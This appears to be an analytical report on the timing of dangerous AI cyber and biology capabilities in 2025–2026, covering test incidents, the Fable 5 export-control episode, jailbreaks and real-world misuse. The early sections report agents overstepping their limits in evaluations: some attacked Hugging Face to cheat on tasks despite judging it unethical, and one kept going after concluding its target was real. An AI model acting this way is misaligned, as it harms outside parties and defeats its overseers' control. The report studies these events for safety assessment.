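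In September AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on this kind of supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on), this time entirely in simulation.

| Test | Models that acted out of bounds | Safeguards off | Trained refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber tests, July | Mainly an unreleased internal model, also GPT-5.6 Sol | Classifiers, product instructions and automatic review of risky actions | Unclear |
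| Anthropic's cyber tests, from April | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an internal research model | Classifiers and misuse monitoring | Kept |
| Irregular's tests of OpenAI models | Not named | "Reduced", without details | Unclear |
| AISI's 122 runs, July | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber classifiers | Probably kept |
| AISI's simulation, September | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber classifiers | Unclear |

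Anthropic states that its models were not helpful-only versions. AISI does not say this about the models it tested, but it explains that it had not thought certain warnings necessary for models "with alignment training", which suggests that the tested models still had that training. A model can therefore cause harm during a test even if it is not a version that answers every request. Opus 4.7 was already on general sale, so only its configuration was unreleased.

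Mythos 5 is also hard to call unreleased. AISI says the configurations it tested were not commercially available, but a Glasswing partner who gave Mythos 5 a hard task and open internet access could come close to AISI's set-up. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

### What the incidents show about ability

The Hugging Face intrusion is strong evidence that the agents had hacking ability by 11 July at the latest, because they found and used previously unknown flaws in real systems without human direction. The main model was never released, so a list of product launches would not include it.

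It is harder to say how much of the ability belonged to a single copy of the model. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar skill probably could not have done alone. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. A customer with one copy and an ordinary budget could presumably do less. But a test that scores each agent separately would understate what a well-funded attacker could do by running hundreds together.

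Anthropic's incidents reveal much less about the models' ability. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. A much weaker model might have done the same given the same targets.

In the AISI runs, the agents attempted things they weren't skilled enough to do. The most serious attempts failed, though AISI says that several nearly succeeded and that their failure depended on people being alert.

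### What they show about behaviour nobody asked for

The agents' written reasoning shows that they exceeded their permitted limits for different reasons. At OpenAI, agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined in to help the group cheat. In Anthropic's tests, the models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 eventually concluded in all four of its runs that its target was real, but never stopped for that reason. The internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic sees a possible improvement in newer models but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

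Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions in the AISI runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and material that earlier agents had left online. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so the 21% does not reliably indicate how often Mythos 5 would go out of bounds elsewhere.

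Difficult or impossible tasks seem to have made the behaviour more likely. The test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Some of AISI's instructions misled the agent into concluding that the exercise had no legitimate solution. But agents also went outside their permitted limits in runs where they had what they needed, so faulty tasks are only part of the explanation.

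AISI reported that in the September simulation, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. These rates alone can't show whether Astra is less obedient or just more skilled, because an agent has to attempt an attack and also be good enough to finish it. If both models had tried in 40% of runs, for example, the difference would be due entirely to skill, with Astra succeeding in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%.

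OpenAI's own test ranked the two models the other way round. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's launch figures showed that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results may be right for their own set-ups, but a 0% rate in one test is weak evidence that an agent will stay within bounds in another.

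### Would the usual safeguards have helped?

Misuse safeguards are meant to stop a person who wants something harmful. Here the person was an evaluator running a legitimate exercise, who would have passed any identity check. Trusted access has the same weakness, since an agent given an authorised task by an approved defender can still attack someone else.

Classifiers might still have stopped the agents, because their actions were recognisable as hacking. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI says its classifiers would have flagged high-risk answers in the test as unsafe. But the assigned exercise was hacking too, so the classifiers would also have blocked the work the evaluators wanted to measure. Classifiers protect ordinary customers but do little for testers or approved defenders, who have good reasons to turn them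 off.

Some of OpenAI's other product safeguards address the agent's behaviour more directly. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and software around OpenAI's coding product cut the agent's tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its earlier level in the best case. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked. The results are promising, but OpenAI designed the new test after it knew what had gone wrong.

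Faster human responses might also have prevented the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several warnings. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff said there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

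Better containment may make it harder to tell when a model first had a capability. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, and an untested model can cross a threshold without anyone recording it. AISI now plans to allow internet access only where testers can justify it. That should protect outsiders, but an agent without the tools a real attacker could download may score lower, which would make the capability's existence date look later than it was.

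## Why was Claude Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026?

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew the model from everyone. The department's order gave no reason, but the company and a presidential adviser soon cited a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the US government's first use of export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

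The order also covered Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model, and the two came back on different days.

| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General release | Release to Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Offline for everyone | Offline for everyone |
| 26 June | Still offline | Commerce clears about 100 US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | Commerce withdraws the controls |
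| 1 July | Back for users worldwide | Back for a set of US organisations, with other partners still waiting |

### How the order came about

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government of the planned release several times and that the government did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then tested the new model and told Anthropic what it found.

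*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the order to a phone call on Thursday 11 June. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials while talking to them about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. Axios reported that at least five other firms also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

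Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that a senior White House official described the controls as "a last resort".

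The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, because US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the country as an export. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models stayed available.

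### Safeguards, weights or users?

Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report on his letter, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). He cited one legal power over emerging technologies essential to national security and another over exports that might reach a foreign military-intelligence service. The letter therefore concerned who might receive the models. His later letter referred to "diversion risks", the export-control term for goods reaching people who should not have them.

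The claim about safeguards came from other public statements. On the night of the order, Anthropic said it understood that the government was responding to a jailbreak of Fable 5. The next day David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side in a post on X. According to Tom's Hardware, he claimed that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted one. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused".

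Sacks's complaint also depended on what the weights could do. According to New Kerala (2026), he argued that a jailbreak of something Anthropic itself had promoted as a "cyberweapon" had to be serious. An unnamed official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration. On this reasoning, the same bypass of a weaker model's safeguards would not have led to an order.

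A jailbreak of Fable 5 does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, since Anthropic had already lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5's users. One explanation is that officials were already uneasy about who had Mythos. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic then said it had added about 50 more. The administration suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, had ties to China. SK Telecom, named in other press accounts as the firm, said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

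Semafor's unnamed sources also said the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that the evidence for this was unclear. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks.

The jailbreak was probably the trigger, since both sides said so in public. The capability of the underlying model made officials take the jailbreak seriously. Concern about foreign access would explain the form of the order and the inclusion of Mythos 5, but the evidence for that concern is weaker because it comes mostly from anonymous sources.

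### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon declined to discuss its talks with the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest public description of Amazon's research. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic tried eight models on the single exploit, and all of them could produce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these retests are right, the Amazon researchers got past a safeguard without reaching any of the skills that Fable 5's weights have and weaker models lack.

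Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak has to get through this "safety margin" before it reaches anything dangerous. Anthropic placed the Amazon finding inside the margin and did not claim that the safeguards had worked as intended. The classifiers had therefore missed something they were supposed to block, but it was something defenders routinely do with other models.

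Anthropic's first account, on 12 June, described only a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company did not mention the exploit code until the end of the month. Given the retests, the code doesn't overturn Anthropic's argument, but officials had some reason to think the company was playing the report down.

### The case against the order, and for it

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and received the Amazon report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the researchers had asked for the kind of help that defenders need every day. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, the Los Angeles Times reported. Both are independent of Anthropic, though Stamos works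 for an AI security company, and that industry wants access to such models.

Stamos also organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. By 16 June nearly 150 security leaders had signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories went further than Stamos's point about the research, writing that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. This claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own tests, in which Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at attacking Firefox. The objection is stronger if limited to what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable 5.

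Anthropic argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. This follows if any bypass is grounds for withdrawal, because no developer can rule out every bypass. But the official who spoke to Axios described a rule only for models at Mythos's level, and in June few if any of Anthropic's competitors had such a model. The rule would begin to affect the whole industry as competitors reached that level, which Anthropic expected to happen within a year.

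The administration could have made a better argument than the one it published. If outside researchers can find a minor bypass within two days of a launch, a hostile state with more time might find a worse one, and by then the stronger skills would already be exposed. The pre-release tests are evidence against this, because expert attackers found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, although the UK AI Security Institute had made some progress toward one. The government has not said publicly how likely it thought a worse bypass was.

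Officials put more weight on Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic later fixed the problem, so the request was feasible, but the fix took much longer than 90 minutes.

Some critics suspected a political motive. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier that year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export controls, asked whether the decision was based on objective security concerns. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

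### The terms of the return

Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 before Fable 5. His letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) reported that about 100 organisations were approved, roughly half the number that had used Mythos before the order. Fable 5 remained restricted, and three days later the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had still not approved its release.

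Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes Lutnick as having determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners. Presumably he meant the vetting of the users and the controls on their access. He can't have meant the cyber classifiers that protect Fable 5, since Mythos 5 users work without them.

For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered both sets extraordinarily strong. If so, the new classifier is probably not the only reason the government changed its mind.

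Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would factor in how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's retests are right, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first measure.

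Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the suspension. He cited an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. It is unclear whether he made Anthropic's promises a formal condition. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) also noted that nobody had explained how the company had dealt with access by foreign nationals. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

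### Which version did the government act against?

The U.S. government cleared Mythos 5 four days before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Access to Mythos 5 was limited to a short list of known users, whereas Fable 5 had a very large public user base. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, read this order as a sign that the government remained wary of making the technology broadly available, even with Anthropic's limits. The decision to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the same time supports this reading.

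The four-day difference is small enough that procedure could also explain it. Officials can approve a hundred American organisations by checking a list, while clearing Fable 5 meant testing a new classifier and getting several agencies to agree.

Outside the United States, the order was reversed, and Fable 5 returned before Mythos 5. A member of the public in Britain could use Fable 5 again on 1 July, while Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to foreign Glasswing partners it had already vetted.

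The government does not seem to have been consistent about what it was restricting. On 12 June it treated the two products alike, which would make sense if it was acting on the weights they share. On 26 June it treated them differently, so the shared weights alone could not have decided the outcome. The strength of the safeguards could not have decided it either, since the less protected product came back first. Lutnick cleared a particular product for particular users that day.

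Lawyers also found the order's legal basis uncertain. *Harvard Law Review*'s essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick restricted the models themselves, although a user who sends a prompt never receives the weights. The Commerce Department had previously held that remote use of software is not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The *Harvard Law Review* essay also considers a theory, which Lutnick did not use, that each answer from a model could be a controlled export. Under that theory, safeguards would matter legally because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 give different answers to the same request.

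The order does not reliably show when the model crossed a capability threshold. Glasswing partners had been using a model of the same class since April. Using the order to date the model's dangerous capability from 12 June would also imply that the capability ended on 30 June. Anthropic reported a new classifier between those dates, but no change to the weights.

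## How far apart do the dates fall?

In cybersecurity, about two months separated the announcement of the first model that could take over a simulated company network from the general release of a safeguarded model of similar ability. Well before either date, by September 2025, a state-backed group was using an ordinary Claude product for espionage. OpenAI first treated one of its models as High in cyber almost five months later. In biology, Anthropic first applied ASL-3 precautions in May 2025, and by early December 2026 nobody had documented a case of mass harm.

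Many of the dates are only bounds, since a capability may have existed for months before a test revealed it.

### The first models to finish a simulated attack

The clearest existence date in cyber comes from The Last Ones, a simulated company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16.

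Opus 4.6 may have been able to finish occasionally. A model with a one-in-ten chance of finishing has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, and ten failures rule out only completion rates above about 26% (at 95% confidence). AISI also capped each run at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the cap. A higher cap might have led to a completion in February.

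The date also depends on which snapshot of a model the testers receive. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview had finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. That snapshot was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. Anthropic gave this stronger snapshot to its partners too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

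A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise a model's chance of completing a long attack. Anterola and colleagues model an attack as a chain and multiply the chances of success at each stage. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model had one try at each, it would need a 96.3% success rate per step to finish 3 runs in 10, and 98.4% to finish 6 in 10. These figures are only a rough guide, because real agents can retry steps and results from just ten runs per snapshot can vary a lot by chance.

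A second developer had a model with this ability within the same month. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI later gave the figure as 3 of 10.

### A harder network, solved by a model already on sale

The Last Ones has no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, which has automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

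On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had cracked its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time and cost as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.

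OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so a model with this ability went on sale 89 days before the announcement. OpenAI was already testing Astra by 7 August, so the existence date is probably no later than that. Sol, released in June, failed, so OpenAI's models probably gained the ability between June and early August. AISI had not yet tested other developers' models on Zero Energy, so another company may have had the ability sooner.

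AISI tested GPT-6 Astra as well as GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November. If AISI had tested only the newer model, a reader might have dated the ability to its release, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra's.

It is debatable whether Zero Energy counts as a well-defended network. It had no human security team, one of Windows' stronger protections was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These weaknesses could make the date too early for an ability to attack hardened targets. However, better tools, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve performance, so AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

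Much of the dispute over existence dates comes from the choice of test. No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025. Models finished The Last Ones a year after that, and Zero Energy later still. People who accept the same scores could therefore defend dates more than a year apart for when AI could first hack like an expert.

AISI's trend in task length gives a rough way to convert a measurement error into months. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If a test understates that length by a factor *k*, and the doubling time is *D* months, the date will be late by

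*D* × log₂ *k*

A threefold understatement would therefore make the date about 7.4 months late, or almost 13 months late with AISI's earlier doubling time of 8 months. Some understatement is likely, because AISI limits these tests to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the trend, and it is unclear whether a new trend has begun.

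### From restricted model to general release

Sixty-three days passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the general release of Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic used the time to develop safeguards it considered strong enough for a public release. The two dates concern different models, but Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic expected users to find comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so the gap between their first use and the general release was longer than 63 days.

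OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra generally available 27 days after its 7 August warning and only two days after the Critical declaration.

Neither general release gave ordinary customers the full ability. Fable 5 had its fallback to Opus 4.8, and Astra's public version refuses requests such as writing a demonstration attack, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. The 63 and 27 days therefore measure only how long it took to sell a safeguarded system.

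### How long until anyone can download it?

An open-weight model of equal ability would end that wait. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared two open-weight models with closed models released earlier. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the simulated network.

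AISI therefore put the delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Adding that delay to 7 April gives a date between early August and early November 2026 for an open-weight model to match Mythos Preview. AISI warns against this kind of projection because GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and future open-weight models might take longer to repeat that jump.

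The next test partly supported the warning. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing body, evaluated it jointly with AISI and found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not block offensive work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If Mythos Preview is a fair stand-in for those frontier models, the open-weight delay, counted from its announcement, was more than 100 days.

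Price could affect misuse as much as the delay does. At advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker looking for poorly defended systems may prefer dozens of attempts with a weaker model to a single attempt with a better one.

### Misuse of ordinary models

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic's investigators noticed unusual activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign. Knutsson reports in *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine* that a group Anthropic linked to the Chinese state with high confidence had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Investigators estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making the main decisions. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in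 November, about two months after detecting it.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted that AI companies' own security analyses showed criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in cyber operations. Most reports of such use describe assistance, but they seldom establish that an attack would have failed without AI.

The largest group of later cases involves ARTEX, a free tool that lets language models run several stages of a security test by themselves. A developer published it in July 2026 for authorised testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers have misused it since at least August. In some intrusions, they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. ARTEX has no model of its own, and the attackers mostly connected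 it to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's low-cost Flash family.

An attacker who combined ARTEX with Claude Code agents exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people at South Korean banks, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. South Korean police also arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations and the theft of about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. In October, a China-aligned group used ARTEX to attack customers of the software company ConnectWise, and the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments.

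At the end of November, Britain's prime minister said that AI tools appeared to have enabled a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the government had not identified the tools and that the statement was not a completed forensic finding. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said the attackers exploited known weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The tools made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

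None of these accounts describes an attacker's model performing at OpenAI's Critical level. In early December, three months after the declaration, there was still no date for public misuse at that level. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July don't count as public misuse, because the developer was running them in its own tests.

### The cyber timeline

The table places each event relative to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A "latest" date means the event happened on or before that date, and an "earliest" date means it happened after that date, if at all.

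| Event | Date | Firm or bound | Days from 7 April 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of Claude Code | Mid-September 2025 | Latest | At least about 204 before | Knutsson |
| OpenAI first treats a model as High | 5 February 2026 | Firm, as a precaution | 61 before | OpenAI |
| Mythos Preview trained | Before 7 April 2026 | Latest | Several weeks before | Partners' early use |
| Mythos Preview announced, first model to finish the 32-step network | 7 April 2026 | Firm for the announcement, latest for the ability | 0 | AISI |
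| Fable 5 on general release | 9 June 2026 | Firm | 63 after | Anthropic |
| Universal jailbreak of Fable 5's cyber safeguards | None reported in tests to July 2026 | Earliest | More than 85 after | Timm and colleagues |
| Open-weight model of equal ability | After 16 July 2026 | Earliest, by comparison with newer models | More than 100 after | CAISI |
| Misuse through ARTEX | August 2026 | Latest | At most 146 after | Infosecurity Magazine |
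| OpenAI can't rule out Critical for Astra | 7 August 2026 | Firm | 122 after | OpenAI |
| OpenAI declares Astra Critical | 1 September 2026 | Firm | 147 after | OpenAI |
| Astra's general release begins | 3 September 2026 | Firm | 149 after | The Indian Express |
| AISI reports the hardened network solved | 1 December 2026 | Latest for the ability | 238 after | Help Net Security |

The earliest misuse in the table came at least 143 days before the first High declaration. The two dates concern different companies' models, so the gap doesn't show that the declaration was late. OpenAI's threshold applies only to OpenAI's models, and Anthropic had set no cyber threshold that Claude could cross.

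An attacker can also do harm with a model that falls short of a threshold. One way a model can reach the High threshold is by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. In the 2025 campaign, people still made the key decisions, most of the attempts failed, and Claude sometimes invented login details. The human operators could make up for what the model lacked, but a model gets no such help in a test of autonomous hacking.

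Something close to High may still have existed by September 2025. OpenAI's definition begins with removing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, and a small team working on 30 targets at once had arguably removed one. Knutsson doesn't report how well defended the breached organisations were, so the account can't settle the question. Either way, the attackers used a safeguarded product, so the harm did not depend on access to a helpful-only version.

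The ARTEX cases make the comparison even rougher. The attackers' favourite models were cheap and showed little sign of safeguards when the work was presented as security testing. A forecaster who waited for the most capable models to cross a threshold would have missed most of this misuse.

### The biology timeline

Several dates could mark the point at which AI first gave novices serious help with biological weapons. The UK AI Security Institute found that models overtook biologists with PhDs on its open-ended questions in early 2024. In late 2024, it saw the first models that could write feasible laboratory protocols, and it later confirmed some of those protocols in a laboratory. But the models it had tested by late 2025 still struggled to design plasmids (rings of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish.

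The institute also tested whether people without a scientific background could use this help. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, this ratio would mean that about 34% of the AI group did.

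A randomised laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026 and using models from mid-2025, had a contrary result. Among novices, 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence of laboratory work, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Both results may be right, because someone can have a sound protocol but lack the manual skill to carry it out.

The trial is weak evidence that AI gives no help. So few people finished in either group that a trial would need more than 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%. The two percentages also don't show whether the models' safeguards were on. If refusals or classifiers limited the answers, the trial measured a safeguarded system, and a helpful-only version might have helped more. If the safeguards were off, the trial is evidence about what the weights could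 do in mid-2025.

Developers acted before this evidence was available. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The next table measures time from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 precautions.

| Event | Date | Firm or bound | Months from May 2025 | Source |
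|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant training finished | Not published | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Models write feasible protocols | Late 2024 | Latest | 5–7 before | UK AI Security Institute |
| Opus 4 on general release with ASL-3 protections | May 2025 | Firm, ability unconfirmed | 0 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI begins treating models as High | July 2025 | Firm, as a precaution | 2 after | OpenAI |
| Universal jailbreaks confirmed in biology | December 2025 | Latest | At most 7 after | UK AI Security Institute |
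| Laboratory trial finds no clear benefit | February 2026 | Firm for publication, models from mid-2025 | 9 after | Hong and colleagues |
| Mythos 5 judged short of CB-2 | June 2026 | Firm for the judgement | 13 after | Anthropic |
| First users in Anthropic's biology access programme | September 2026 | Latest | At most 16 after | Anthropic |
| Open-weight model of equal ability | Not established | Unknown | Unknown | None |
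| Documented mass harm | None by early December 2026 | Earliest | More than 18 after | None |

The existence date could therefore be late 2024 if written guidance is enough, or later than mid-2025 if novices must actually do better in a laboratory. The ASL-3 release of May 2025 falls between these dates but doesn't show which is right, because it was only a precaution. AISI's open-weight delay can't fill in the missing row, because AISI measured it only for cyber and warned against applying it to other fields.

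### Why misuse dates usually run late

The first documented misuse is rarely the first to occur, because many victims never report an attack and some never notice it. Anterola and colleagues cite $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2024, about 3% of their $500 billion estimate for worldwide damage. The figures cover different places and kinds of cost, so 3% is not a reporting rate, but a gap this large suggests that official reports miss a great deal.

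Misuse is also easier to detect with some models than with others. A developer can search its own customers' accounts for misuse, as Anthropic did in 2025, but it can't watch an open-weight model running on an attacker's computer. Investigators know part of what they do about ARTEX because attackers were careless. Shivam reports in *ARTEX explained* that the security firm Check Point gained access to the databases of 10 badly configured copies. Check Point also identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX's control panel, but some may not have belonged to attackers, because the tool has lawful uses.

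Disclosure adds more delay. The FBI published its ARTEX warning on 13 November, at least 74 days after the misuse began. Investigators may have good reasons to wait, such as warning victims or arresting suspects, but a forecast that depends on public evidence could reach its deadline before they publish.

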